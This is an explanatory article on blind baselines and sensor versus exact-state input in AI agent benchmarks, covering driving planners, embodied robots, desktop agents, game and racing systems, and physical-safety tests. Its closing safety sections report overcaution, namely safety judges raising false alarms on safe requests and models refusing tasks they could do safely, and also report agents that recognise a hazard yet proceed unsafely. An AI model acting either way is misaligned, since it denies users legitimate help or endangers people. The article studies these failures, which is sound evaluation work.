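
The best-known blind baseline for an agent comes from nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded 20-second drives. Researchers often use it for "open-loop" tests, in which a planner receives a recording up to some moment and predicts the car's path over the next three seconds, but the prediction never steers a car. Software measures how far the predicted path is from the one the human driver took, and whether a car following it would have hit anything.

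*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested AD-MLP, a small neural network with no camera or laser scanner. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a camera-based planner. AD-MLP's collision rate was higher, 0.19% against 0.14%, but that difference comes from only two or three of 4,819 samples. Zhai and colleagues called the model an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

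In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) suspected that the car's past positions leaked part of the answer, because a human driver had produced them. They removed the positions from the input and called the resulting model Ego-MLP. They also added a measure of how often a predicted path crosses the edge of the road.

| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
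|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (motion and command, no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD with cameras and motion data | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD trained without motion data | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

The collision rates differ from those of Zhai and colleagues partly because Li and colleagues used a finer grid to detect collisions.

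Ego-MLP roughly matches VAD on the two usual measures. Blanking VAD's cameras left it unable to detect any objects, yet added only 9 centimetres to its average error. Halving its speed reading, with the cameras working, raised the average error to 3.19 metres. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the planner hardly depends on its cameras is right for the average error, but without images VAD's collision rate rose by more than half and its paths crossed the road edge 50% more often. The cameras contributed to safety in a small number of cases that barely affect the average.

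### Why copying recent motion works

About 74% of nuScenes is straight driving, where a car's current speed and direction are a good guide to its position three seconds later. A planner without motion data has to estimate the speed from images. If the car is moving at 10 metres per second and the planner estimates 10.5, its predictions are off by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres after one, two and three seconds. This average error of 1 metre occurs even if the planner has detected every pedestrian, and a speedometer reading removes it.

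The car's motion also partly reflects what the human driver saw. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver brakes, and the braking appears in the planner's input. A planner that simply continues the braking will seem to have detected the pedestrian. The command also contains information about the future, since in the version Zhai and colleagues describe, "turn left" means the recorded car moves more than 2 metres left within the next three seconds. Camera-based planners receive the same command, so it doesn't favour AD-MLP, but it makes turns easier for all of them.

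Real cars measure their speed, so it is not privileged information. But speed and a driving command are nearly enough for a good score on nuScenes, which is a flaw in the benchmark.

Newer closed-loop tests let the planner drive a simulated car, so its mistakes affect what happens next and its recent motion no longer reflects a human driver's reactions. One such test, Bench2Drive, has 220 routes. *ReAL-AD* (2025) explains that Bench2Drive measures the share of routes completed without violations and a driving score that combines progress with infractions. On another such test, *DriveE2E* (2025), AD-MLP succeeded in only 1% of runs.

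AD-MLP also had the largest open-loop error on DriveE2E, which covers a wider range of driving. The problem therefore came partly from the easy scenes in nuScenes and partly from the open-loop method. Closed-loop tests also have a weakness, because simulated images and drivers differ from real ones.

### Household tasks without images

In *EmbodiedBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran language models on 1,128 simulated robot tasks and repeated the tests without images for two of the models. The table gives success rates as percentages.

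| Tasks | GPT-4o, with / without images | GPT-4o mini, with / without images |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in ALFRED | 56.3 / 58.0 | 24.0 / 31.3 |
| Household tasks in Habitat | 59.0 / 56.0 | 32.7 / 36.7 |
| Navigation to an object | 57.7 / 17.4 | 32.8 / 8.3 |
| Control of a robot arm | 28.9 / 16.2 | 4.8 / 6.6 |

In the household tasks, the model picks from a list of high-level actions, which gives it much of the information it would otherwise get from the images. In ALFRED, the list has 171 to 298 entries, such as "find an apple", which name the objects in the scene. The "find" action takes the robot to the object wherever it is. To put washed lettuce in the fridge, a model can choose "find" for the lettuce, the sink and the fridge in turn without knowing what the kitchen looks like.

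The prompt also includes ten worked examples, and the software gives feedback on whether each action was valid, which may include the reason for a failure. Both affected GPT-4o's success rate on the basic ALFRED tasks more than the images did. The rate fell by 10 points without the feedback, and from 64% to around 40% without the examples.

Even the tasks meant to test vision were often solvable from text. One group of tasks describes objects by their appearance, and GPT-4o scored 6 points higher on it without images in both household environments. In one Habitat task, the robot has to take "a small red object with green top" to a large grey piece of furniture with a backrest. The action list includes a strawberry and a sofa, so a model can guess both.

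The navigation prompt has no such list. The model moves the robot 25 centimetres or turns it 90 degrees at a time, and without images it gets little feedback beyond whether a move was blocked. On tasks where the target started out of view, removing the images cut GPT-4o's success rate from 55% to zero.

For the robot arm, the prompt includes object coordinates computed by detection and pose-estimation software. GPT-4o probably solved 16% of these tasks without images because it had the positions and could guess which object was which. Yang and colleagues conclude that low-level tasks depend much more on vision than high-level ones. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, but the level of the actions matters mainly because of the information that comes with them. If the high-level "find" action worked only on objects in view, the household tasks would depend more on vision.

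### Desktop tasks that a script can do

Epoch AI classified OSWorld's 361 tasks by hand and found that about 15% need only a terminal. In one of these, the agent must force-quit a frozen word processor from the command line. In another 30%, a script can replace much of the clicking. One such task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which takes a few lines of Python once the agent knows which file is open.

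These figures come from Epoch AI's judgment of what the tasks require, not from running agents without a screen, so they are not a blind baseline. Most agents would still need to look at the screen to see which file a task refers to. An agent that declared every task infeasible without looking would get about 8% of them right, because the makers designed that share to be impossible.

Withholding a code tool doesn't fully prevent scripting. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for editing spreadsheets even though its harness had no separate tool for running code. Scripted solutions are misleading only if the results are used to claim that an agent can read a screen and use a mouse.

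Recent scores are too high to come from scripts alone. Claude Fable 5 reached its 86.0% on Yutori's leaderboard without coding actions. Even if it solved every task in Epoch AI's two script-friendly groups, it must also have solved about three-quarters of the rest. That fraction is rough because the maintainers keep revising the tasks.

The newer OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Longer tasks are not necessarily more visual, because a script may save even more clicking in a long spreadsheet job than in a short one.

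### Robots that need the camera but miss the object

If an agent's score collapses without images, the agent uses its camera for something, but it may not use it well. In LIBERO, for example, the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for barely visible shifts in where objects start. Many of the systems tested on it are vision-language-action models like MolmoAct, which turn images and instructions into arm movements.

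In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. All three score above 90% on the standard version, but their success rates fell to zero or close to it in most cases when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks with moved objects.

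The failures suggest that the models were repeating memorised movements. A model told to pick up the salad dressing grasped a can of alphabet soup that the researchers had put in its place. When they left the spot empty, the model closed the gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still fetched the salad dressing. Changing an object's colour or rewording the instruction harmed performance less, but Zhou and colleagues call this "illusory robustness", because a model that ignores a detail won't be affected when that detail changes.

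LIBERO passes the blind test, since success rates fell to near zero when *DeRail* (2026) replaced the camera images with one constant average image. The policies seem to use the picture to recognise a familiar situation and continue the movement that usually follows. For example, *DeRail* trained a policy on the instruction "remain still", then gave that instruction when the gripper was already close to an object. The policy often grasped the object anyway.

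LIBERO may require a camera less than the collapse suggests. A constant average image is unlike anything in the policies' training, so they may have failed because the input was unfamiliar. A policy trained without a camera might do much better, since the objects hardly move.

In other respects these policies are the opposite of VAD, which relied on its speed reading and made little use of its cameras. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), one policy still succeeded 97% of the time when given completely wrong readings of the robot arm's position, probably because the arm was visible in its camera images.

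Jiang and colleagues removed the language instead of the camera, training a small network that receives images and a task number rather than a written instruction. It scored between 92.4% and 100% on LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and came within one point of the best published result on three of them. A high LIBERO score therefore doesn't require understanding instructions.

The policy may still need to know which task it faces. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), when the instruction was removed altogether, performance collapsed only in the group where every task has the same scene, falling to 8.8%. In the other groups, the policy can identify the task from the scene. On RoboCasa, which has more varied kitchens and objects, Jiang and colleagues' network scored 18.8%, compared with 79.2% for the best published system.

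Jiang and colleagues also criticise LIBERO-PRO because its changes go beyond what the models saw in training, so a lower score may only mean that the models generalise poorly. Their own experiment on CALVIN, a test in which a robot attempts five tabletop tasks in a row, avoids this problem. During training, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always uses the same positions. When the researchers drew new positions from the training range, the average number of tasks completed by one model, X-VLA, fell from 4.17 to 3.14. The averages for two older models fell by 0.75 and 0.50.

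This is better evidence than LIBERO-PRO gives that models adapt to the fixed layout of a test. The drop is also much smaller than on LIBERO-PRO, which suggests that unfamiliar positions explain a good part of the collapse there, though the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

### What a blind baseline can't rule out

A low blind score may only mean that the blind agent was weak. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a blind model on some of a benchmark's own questions and answers, then testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, this raised a blind model's score by 17.9 points. Removing questions that were easy to guess lowered another trained model's blind score from 44.7% to 32.0%. AD-MLP was also a demanding baseline because it had trained on nuScenes. GPT-4o had no special training for the household tasks, so a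 trained blind agent might do even better on them.

A high blind score doesn't prove that the agent ignores its images when it has them. GPT-4o's ALFRED scores with and without images are nearly equal, but it may have solved different tasks in each condition. Comparing the results task by task would show whether the images helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

A blind baseline also doesn't show how much an agent would gain from better perception. Measuring that gain requires a comparison with exact state, like the one Fu and colleagues made in CaP-X.

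Finally, the shortcut may be in the picture itself. Jiang and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Such a classifier would fail without images, so the benchmark would appear to measure vision. To find this kind of shortcut, a researcher has to keep the picture and change one thing in it, for example by removing the tag or moving the salad dressing.

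## Game and racing champions before and after the move to sensors

Several famous AI victories over people came from systems that received exact values from a game, a simulator or a tracking system. Developers later built versions of some of these systems with input closer to a person's. The tasks were much harder than those in the paired puzzle tests, and the human opponents were often among the best in the world. However, the evidence is less controlled because developers rarely changed only the input.

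| Case | Input in an early win over people | Later input | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | Values from the game's interface | No change | None |
| StarCraft II | List of visible units across the whole map | The same kind of list, limited by a movable view | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Air combat | Exact positions in a simulator | Real aircraft | Live flights |
| Gran Turismo | Exact shape of the track ahead | Small camera image and onboard readings | Faster than the best human laps |
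| Drone racing | Position measured by cameras around the hall | Sensors on the drone | Won a knockout race against people |

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight over a large map, and each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that learned the game by playing against itself. OpenAI (2018) reported that the networks received about 20,000 numbers at each step, through an interface that the game's maker provides for bots. The numbers covered what a human player is allowed to know, such as the health and position of every visible unit. The networks received all of this information at once, whereas a person has to click on units and move around the map to find it.

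The numbers also lacked some things that people see on the screen, including, for a time, the zones where one hero's weapon rains shrapnel. The networks learned to move a hero out of such a zone when its health dropped, but they couldn't avoid entering the zone in the first place.

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both of its games against top players at The International, the biggest Dota 2 tournament. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the networks had trained for only about a week under a new rule that removed some of their item deliveries, but OpenAI did not blame the rule for the losses. In April 2019, the system beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It received exact values from the game both times, so exact input was not enough to win. The 2019 version had a larger network and much more training, and it won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version, according to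 OpenAI.

OpenAI then let the public play against the system. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it won 99% of the remaining games. These games used only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the system bought items according to hand-written rules.

The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG still received about 16,000 values from the game. OpenAI Five's record therefore shows how well a machine can play Dota 2 from exact values, but not how much worse it would play from the screen.

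### AlphaStar and the movable view

StarCraft II players gather resources, build an army and command it in real time. The main screen shows only part of the map, so they must constantly choose where to look. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its AlphaStar system had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. TLO was not playing the race (one of three playable factions) he specialised in.

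DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a system that received a list of units and their properties. The list covered the whole map at once but left out enemy units hidden from a human player. DeepMind then built a version that had to move a virtual camera and could perceive only what was in view. MaNa beat a prototype of this version in an exhibition game.

That loss is weak evidence that the camera hurt AlphaStar's play. It was a single game, the prototype had trained for only seven days, and MaNa had already played AlphaStar five times. DeepMind trained two new agents, one with the camera and one without, and rated them on an internal leaderboard. The camera agent was almost as strong, so DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than its view of the map. But the ratings came from games among AlphaStar agents, which may be worse than a professional at exploiting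 an opponent whose camera is elsewhere.

In a later experiment, agents did perform worse with a camera. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, compared agents that had only learned to imitate human games. Against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, the agent without a camera won 96% of the time and the agent with one won 87%, so the camera roughly tripled the failure rate. Reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap by teaching the agent where to look.

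The final AlphaStar used the camera and could take at most 22 actions every five seconds. It played anonymously online and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its highest rating, 6,275, was close to TLO's 6,336, although the earlier version had beaten TLO 5–0. The camera alone can't explain that difference, because DeepMind also tightened the action limit, added two races and more maps, and redesigned the training.

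AlphaStar's "camera" limited how much of the unit list the agent received. With it, AlphaStar came to share some of the limits on human attention, but the camera never produced a picture, so the agent never had to recognise a unit from pixels. For enemy units outside the view, the list gave only the owner, the position and a "display type", which shows, for example, that an entry is a snapshot of a building now hidden from the player. For units inside the view, the list included facts that people have to remember or infer, such as how soon a unit could attack again.

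### From simulated dogfights to a real jet

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020 to prepare for a larger programme called Air Combat Evolution. Eight finalists flew simulated F-16 fighter jets in one-on-one combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the entries as ranging from rule-based programs to systems that learned everything from data. The winning agent went on to beat a human F-16 pilot in the simulator. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, whereas a pilot in a cockpit has to watch the opponent and can lose sight of it during a hard turn.

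The larger programme ended with live flights of full-sized aircraft. These seriously tested whether an agent trained in simulation can control a real jet, with real delays and airflow. They did not necessarily test perception, because one aircraft can radio its position to another, which lets an agent fight a real opponent without finding it through a camera or radar. Comparing the flights with the trials would require knowing where the agent got the opponent's position and how accurate that position was.

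### Gran Turismo from a small picture

Gran Turismo is a series of realistic racing games. In 2022, Sony's agent Gran Turismo Sophy beat top human drivers, both in time trials and in races with other cars. Its input included the exact shape of the track ahead. In the version that later researchers describe, this consisted of 59 points along each edge of the track and 59 along the centre line, each with three coordinates, for a total of 531 numbers. The points extended up to six seconds ahead at the car's current speed, which is often farther than a driver entering a tight bend can see.

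An earlier agent, which Imamura, Seno and colleagues built in *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used the game's pictures. It drove at the level of expert humans but did not beat the fastest ones.

In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), Vasco, Seno and colleagues trained an agent that received an image of only 64 by 64 pixels and 17 values that a car could measure itself, such as its speed, acceleration and recent steering. They tested it on three tracks, each with lap times from more than 130,000 people. The agent beat the fastest human time in 94% of its laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and all of them at Spa.

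They also retrained Sophy for the same races, with the same reward, training settings and steering controls. The two agents had comparable lap times. This is the best evidence in these histories that a sensor-based agent can match a state-based one, because the researchers held so much else fixed. But the agent drove alone, its pictures had none of the glare or dirt of a real camera, and its speed readings came straight from the game.

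Training still used exact state. A second network, called a critic, helped the agent learn by estimating how well the car was likely to do from its current situation. The critic received the exact track shape, while the driving network received only the picture and the onboard values. The car doesn't need the critic after training. DeepMind had used a similar method with AlphaStar, whose critic also received the opponent's observations. In one comparison, agents trained this way won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents whose critic lacked that information.

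*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to races against other cars. The driving network was given a memory to keep track of opponents that had left its view. The agent consistently beat the game's built-in drivers. Lee and colleagues call it champion-level, but beating built-in drivers is weaker evidence than Sophy's wins over human champions.

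### Drones with and without external tracking

In drone racing, pilots steer small drones through gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Researchers tried sensors first in this sport. *The Artificial Intelligence behind the winning entry* (2021) reports that the first autonomous race, in 2016, required drones to do all sensing and computing onboard. Soon afterwards, another team's drone lost to an expert pilot by only a few seconds. Humans were still ahead in 2019, when a professional pilot flew the course of a million-dollar AI competition in 6 seconds.

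In June 2022, an autonomous drone in Zurich beat three champion pilots in time trials. A motion-capture system measured its position with cameras around the hall. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) acknowledges that the drone had near-perfect information about its own state and also reacted faster than the pilots. The win therefore can't be credited to exact position data alone.

In the same year, a Zurich research group raced its drones against three of the world's best pilots, according to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023). With motion capture, the drones flew significantly faster laps than the pilots, and they could still win races using only onboard sensors.

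In April 2025, a competition in Abu Dhabi banned external positioning. Drones had to fly two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the system that won both the main contest for AI teams and a knockout tournament that included human pilots. The system navigated with a single camera and other onboard sensors. It came only third in a race with four drones flying at once, because it had no way to avoid collisions.

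Other teams at the same event did less well against people. The drone in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) came third in the main contest, passing all 22 gates in 36.8 seconds, but it passed only 8 gates in the contest with human pilots. *On Your Own* (2025), another project without external tracking, lists the human as the winner. Drones with onboard sensing can beat strong pilots, but results still vary a lot between systems and events.

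### Criteria for a fair contest

In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), Canaan, Salge, Togelius and Nealen list seven ways in which a contest between a person and a machine can be unfair:

- **Input.** Do both sides receive the same information in the same form?
- **Output.** Do they have the same actions, speed and precision?
- **Experience.** Have they spent the same time playing?
- **Knowledge.** Have they had access to the same facts and strategies compiled by others?
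- **Compute.** Do they have the same computing power, however one measures that for a brain?
- **Psychology.** Do fear and tiredness affect both?
- **Common sense.** Do both know, for example, that fire is usually dangerous?

They conclude that only a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could satisfy all seven. The list still helps identify the differences that matter to a particular claim. The table shows how OpenAI Five's match against OG and the camera-based Gran Turismo agent fare on the four that are easiest to check.

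| | OpenAI Five | Gran Turismo agent with a camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Values for all visible units at once; people have to click and scroll | A far coarser picture than people see, plus exact onboard readings |
| Output | Chooses a spell and its target directly; reacts in 217 milliseconds on average | Acts ten times a second, with a cap on how fast it can turn the wheel |
| Experience | An average of 250 years of simulated play per day | Repeated practice in the game |
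| Knowledge | Developers wrote the shopping plans | Exact track shape guided the training |

The Gran Turismo agent had little unfair advantage in input. Its exact readings helped, but its picture was much worse than a driver's. OpenAI Five had a clear input advantage, though nobody measured how large it was. OpenAI reduced one output advantage by raising the system's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds before its 2018 matches, and noticed no change in how it played. Critics cited by Canaan and colleagues were not satisfied, because the networks could still interrupt a spell or combine powerful abilities with timing that seemed impossible for people.

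*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction between performance and competence to people and machines, and proposes three ways to make such comparisons fair. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

OpenAI's added delay and AlphaStar's camera both limited the machine. Firestone cites a constant view of the complete map as one ability that may explain why game-playing systems use strange strategies. For OpenAI Five, researchers could go further and reveal a unit's details only after the system selects it. They could also change the human players' conditions by showing them every visible unit's health and items. If the players then did much better, the difference in input had contributed a lot to the original result. The corresponding test in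 Gran Turismo would have people drive from a 64-by-64 picture, which would probably make the agent's lead much larger.

The two approaches differ on whether each side may be given its own version of the task. Firestone notes that psychologists studying reward may give rodents water and adult humans money, since paying a rodent in dollars would reveal nothing about how it learns. By the same reasoning, giving a machine a list of units may be a fair way to test its strategy, even though the list fails Canaan and colleagues' input criterion. For the test to be fair, the list must contain only what a person could know at that moment. OpenAI Five's list contained more than that, because no person can check the whole map at once.

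### Was exact state right for studying strategy?

Berner and colleagues used values instead of pixels because they wanted to study planning and decisions, not vision, and because drawing every training game would have taken many times more computation. Canaan and colleagues agree with the general approach, arguing that work on game strategy would stall needlessly if researchers had to solve computer vision first. They suggest that researchers first get a result with convenient input and then try to repeat it with less.

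This is convincing for a game like Go. A person had to enter the board positions for AlphaGo, the program that beat champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but a camera would not have made it play better. Both players can see the whole board, so receiving the position as symbols gave AlphaGo no extra information about strategy.

In StarCraft II and Dota 2, the argument is only partly right, because deciding where to look is part of the strategy. A StarCraft player may attack in two places because the opponent can watch only one closely, a tactic that is much less effective against a system that sees both at once. After the camera was added, TLO reported that AlphaStar "doesn't always catch everything at the same time" when he attacked in several places. The full list had therefore removed a strategic problem as well as a visual one.

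DeepMind's eventual interface would have been a better choice for studying strategy than OpenAI's. It gives the agent a list of objects, so the agent doesn't have to recognise pixels but must still choose where to look. The game still doesn't have to draw anything, although camera moves add actions to every game, so training takes more computation. OpenAI's choice was reasonable given its budget and stated aim. Its claim that the remaining differences did not significantly bias the comparison with people is less well supported, because it published no version with a restricted view for comparison.

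### What changed along with the sensors

Sensor-based systems have matched some of the earlier state-based wins, most clearly in Gran Turismo time trials and drone racing, so exact state is not necessary for beating people at those tasks. The original systems still might not have won without it, because later teams had better training methods, cheaper computing, and the knowledge that the goal could be reached. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that rendering Dota 2's pixels would require thousands of GPUs, so a team might have kept using exact values even if an agent could have learned to play as well from pixels.

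The rules also changed between tests. AlphaStar's final test had more races and maps than its first matches, and the Abu Dhabi drones flew a different course from those in Zurich. Some of these changes made the later task harder, so a lower score would not necessarily have meant that using sensors hurt performance. The two direct comparisons avoid most of these problems, but their results differ. Replacing exact track points with a picture reduced the Gran Turismo agent's performance little, if at all, while restricting the view lowered the imitation-trained StarCraft agent's score by nine points. This may be because a driver mainly needs to see the road directly ahead, whereas a StarCraft player has to watch a whole map.

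Failed attempts are also hard to count, because a team that replaces exact state with a camera and ends up with a slower car may never publish the result. Published histories therefore probably make the move to sensors look easier than it is. Competitions give a better idea of the failure rate because organisers record every entrant, including the drone that stopped after 8 of 22 gates.

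## Safety tests in words, in images and in page code

Exact input can help an agent win a game or finish a chore, but in a safety test it can also reveal the answer. The sentence "a knife lies beside the child" mentions two of perhaps a hundred things in a room, and a reader can tell that the knife matters because someone chose to mention it. A camera image also shows the toys, the curtains and the washing-up. An agent that recognises the danger in the sentence may overlook it in the image.

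Symbolic input can also make an agent look less safe than it is. If a test lists a machine's parts but leaves out its red warning light, an agent that would have heeded the light may switch the machine on.

### Injuries in text and on video

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure how well models recognize everyday physical dangers. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the first set, which had text questions drawn from hospital injury reports and separate questions about images. Models judged whether something was safe and were scored on how often they agreed with people. Google's two models did similarly well, and the company concluded that both had a strong understanding of physical safety in text and images.

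Later that year, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presented ASIMOV-2.0, which has more probing scenarios and adds video. In one of its 319 text scenarios, a three-year-old has in his mouth a pill from a grandmother's pill case, and the model has to choose the most likely injury from a short list. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all scored above 90% on questions of this kind. The scenario mentions little besides the child and the pill, so answering requires knowledge that pills can poison children but not the ability to notice the pill.

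The video part has 287 computer-generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds. Every model family recognised risks less accurately in the clips than in the text. The gap was 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5, but much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These gaps don't measure the effect of the input alone, because the text and the videos cover different incidents. All but six of the text scenarios involve a possible injury, whereas 193 of the clips show no realistic injury, and some of those could be confusing. A model that tends to predict danger could therefore do well on the text and badly on the clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped to generate the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage, although people supplied the correct answers. A paired version would describe each clip in words, including any harmless objects, and use the same questions for both.

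Video also tests when to act, which the text leaves out. Jindal and colleagues asked models for the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the human answers on average, and within half a second for 56% of the clips. Answering slightly early does little harm, but answering 0.75 seconds late can matter, because a dropped object falls almost three metres in that time.

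A third part of ASIMOV-2.0 gives the model a written limit and a picture. For example, a robot may be unable to lift anything over 20 kg, and the model has to point to the objects the robot can safely lift. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The model has to judge a crate's weight from its size and material in the picture, whereas with a list entry such as "crate: 25 kg" it would only have to compare two numbers.

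Jindal and colleagues then trained a model on 200 further examples to write a symbolic description of the picture before it answered, listing every object and marking each one as allowed or forbidden. The trained model broke the limits less often than any of the major models they compared. The training also rewarded the model for avoiding forbidden objects, so the list may not explain the whole improvement.

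### The same laboratory as a picture and as a list

*Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a paired test. It presents 394 laboratory scenes, 164 of them hazardous, both as images and as scene graphs, which are text lists of the objects and their relationships. Two people checked that each image matched its graph. Models detected hazards best from graphs that didn't label anything as hazardous, and worst from images alone. They did better with images when they were also given the graph, or when they wrote a graph of the image before answering.

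The models recognised many of the hazards once they had a list, so they must have had the necessary knowledge of laboratory safety. But the graphs make the search easier because they include only selected details of each scene. The researchers also discarded ten scenes whose hazards a single image couldn't show. This was necessary for a fair comparison, but it leaves out dangers such as a flask that has been heating for too long.

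Replacing images with captions doesn't always make models safer. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tests models on risks in daily life and deliberately keeps the content of each image out of the accompanying text. With captions instead of images, two of the three models tested did not improve, and the third improved by only about 4.75%. Two earlier studies had found that models were safer with captions. The results probably differ because some of the newer test's hazards are small visual details, which captions tend to omit. A caption helps when its writer notices the danger, but a model writing the caption may miss the same detail.

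*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models' laboratory judgments depend on having the right image. Eight models answered 100 questions about experiments, first with the correct images and then with images from other experiments. Their average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. This drop probably exaggerates how much the correct images help, because wrong images can mislead a model as well as deprive it of evidence. Experts who read the best models' answers found that the models erred mainly by misreading the evidence or by reaching decisions that conflicted with it.

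### How much the instruction gives away

Users usually give robots instructions in words, and the words alone may suggest danger. *HazardArena* (2026) uses paired safe and unsafe scenes to study a safety judge, a model that can stop a robot before it does something dangerous. With text alone, the judge caught many of the unsafe cases but raised false alarms in 25% to 30% of the safe ones, depending on model size. Adding the image cut false alarms to about 15%. With the image alone, the judge was unreliable.

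In text alone, a request to hand someone a knife may sound dangerous whichever way the blade points, because only the picture shows whether it points at the person. A text-only test of a model that judges such requests would therefore accurately measure how well it catches danger, but would overstate how often it would block safe requests if it had a camera.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models do with only the instruction. The test has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images. A video-generation model made the scenes, because staging real accidents would be unsafe. For each task, the tested model has to choose a response, such as going ahead, with or without precautions, refusing or asking a question. It also has to name any hazard and give a suitable next action.

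On the single-image tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol got everything right 50.3% of the time with both the instruction and the image, and 32.3% of the time with only the instruction. It therefore reached nearly two-thirds of its full score without the image. The model can refuse an openly harmful request from the instruction alone, and some of its other correct answers were probably guesses. It scored 13.2% with only the image, but this is a poor measure of how well it interprets images, because it wasn't given the user's request.

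The order reversed on the sequences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.4% with the full input, 22.2% with only the instruction and 30.7% with only the images, which often show what the robot is trying to do. Removing the earlier images lowered its score by 14.3 points, and shuffling them lowered it by 13.0. A test that describes only the present state of the room, however accurately, would leave out this history. Four weaker models lost much less without the history, and shuffling it barely affected them, so they made little use of the order of events.

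### Seeing a hazard and going ahead anyway

An agent that pours water beside a live socket may have failed to see the socket, seen it without recognizing the danger, or recognized the danger and poured anyway. The accident looks the same in all three cases, but better cameras would prevent it only in the first.

Purely symbolic tests show that AI agents can miss hazards for reasons other than poor perception. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) describes 942 scenarios in a formal planning language, which lists the objects, the facts about them and the actions available. Thirteen language models often refused plainly unsafe commands but struggled with dangers that arose from the situation. Even when a description includes every relevant fact, the model may still have to work out that two of them are dangerous together.

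Predicting what an action will do is also harder than naming a risk. In ASIMOV-2.0's text scenarios, the three strongest models identified the likely injury 92% of the time on average, but the best models scored only about 74% when judging whether a proposed action would make the injury more or less likely. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) scores perception, planning and action separately, and found that agents built on nine vision-language models systematically failed to plan safely around the hazards they recognised.

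The table breaks down Cui and colleagues' results in more detail for the image sequences in which the robot should have continued with precautions. It follows 100 such tasks through the three checks. One column adds up to 99 because of rounding.

| Outcome per 100 tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of response | 31 | 30 | 36 |
| Right response, but wrong hazard named | 5 | 4 | 14 |
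| Right response and hazard, but poor handling | 13 | 18 | 29 |
| Everything correct | 51 | 48 | 20 |

GPT-6 Astra named the wrong hazard in only 4 of the 100 tasks, but in 18 it identified the danger and then proposed an unsuitable action or left out necessary precautions. A test that checked only whether the model could detect a hazard would have missed those 18 failures.

The first row is harder to interpret because a model can choose the wrong response for opposite reasons. It may overlook the danger and carry on, or notice it and refuse a task it could have done safely. Claude went ahead without precautions in only 3.4% of all sequences that called for some kind of caution, so most of its wrong choices did not come from overlooking the danger.

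### The exam's safety suite

A robot's written answer can be safe even if its movements would not be. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, argues that static text tests are too limited for this reason. A robot's actions change its surroundings, and a single action can create a new danger.

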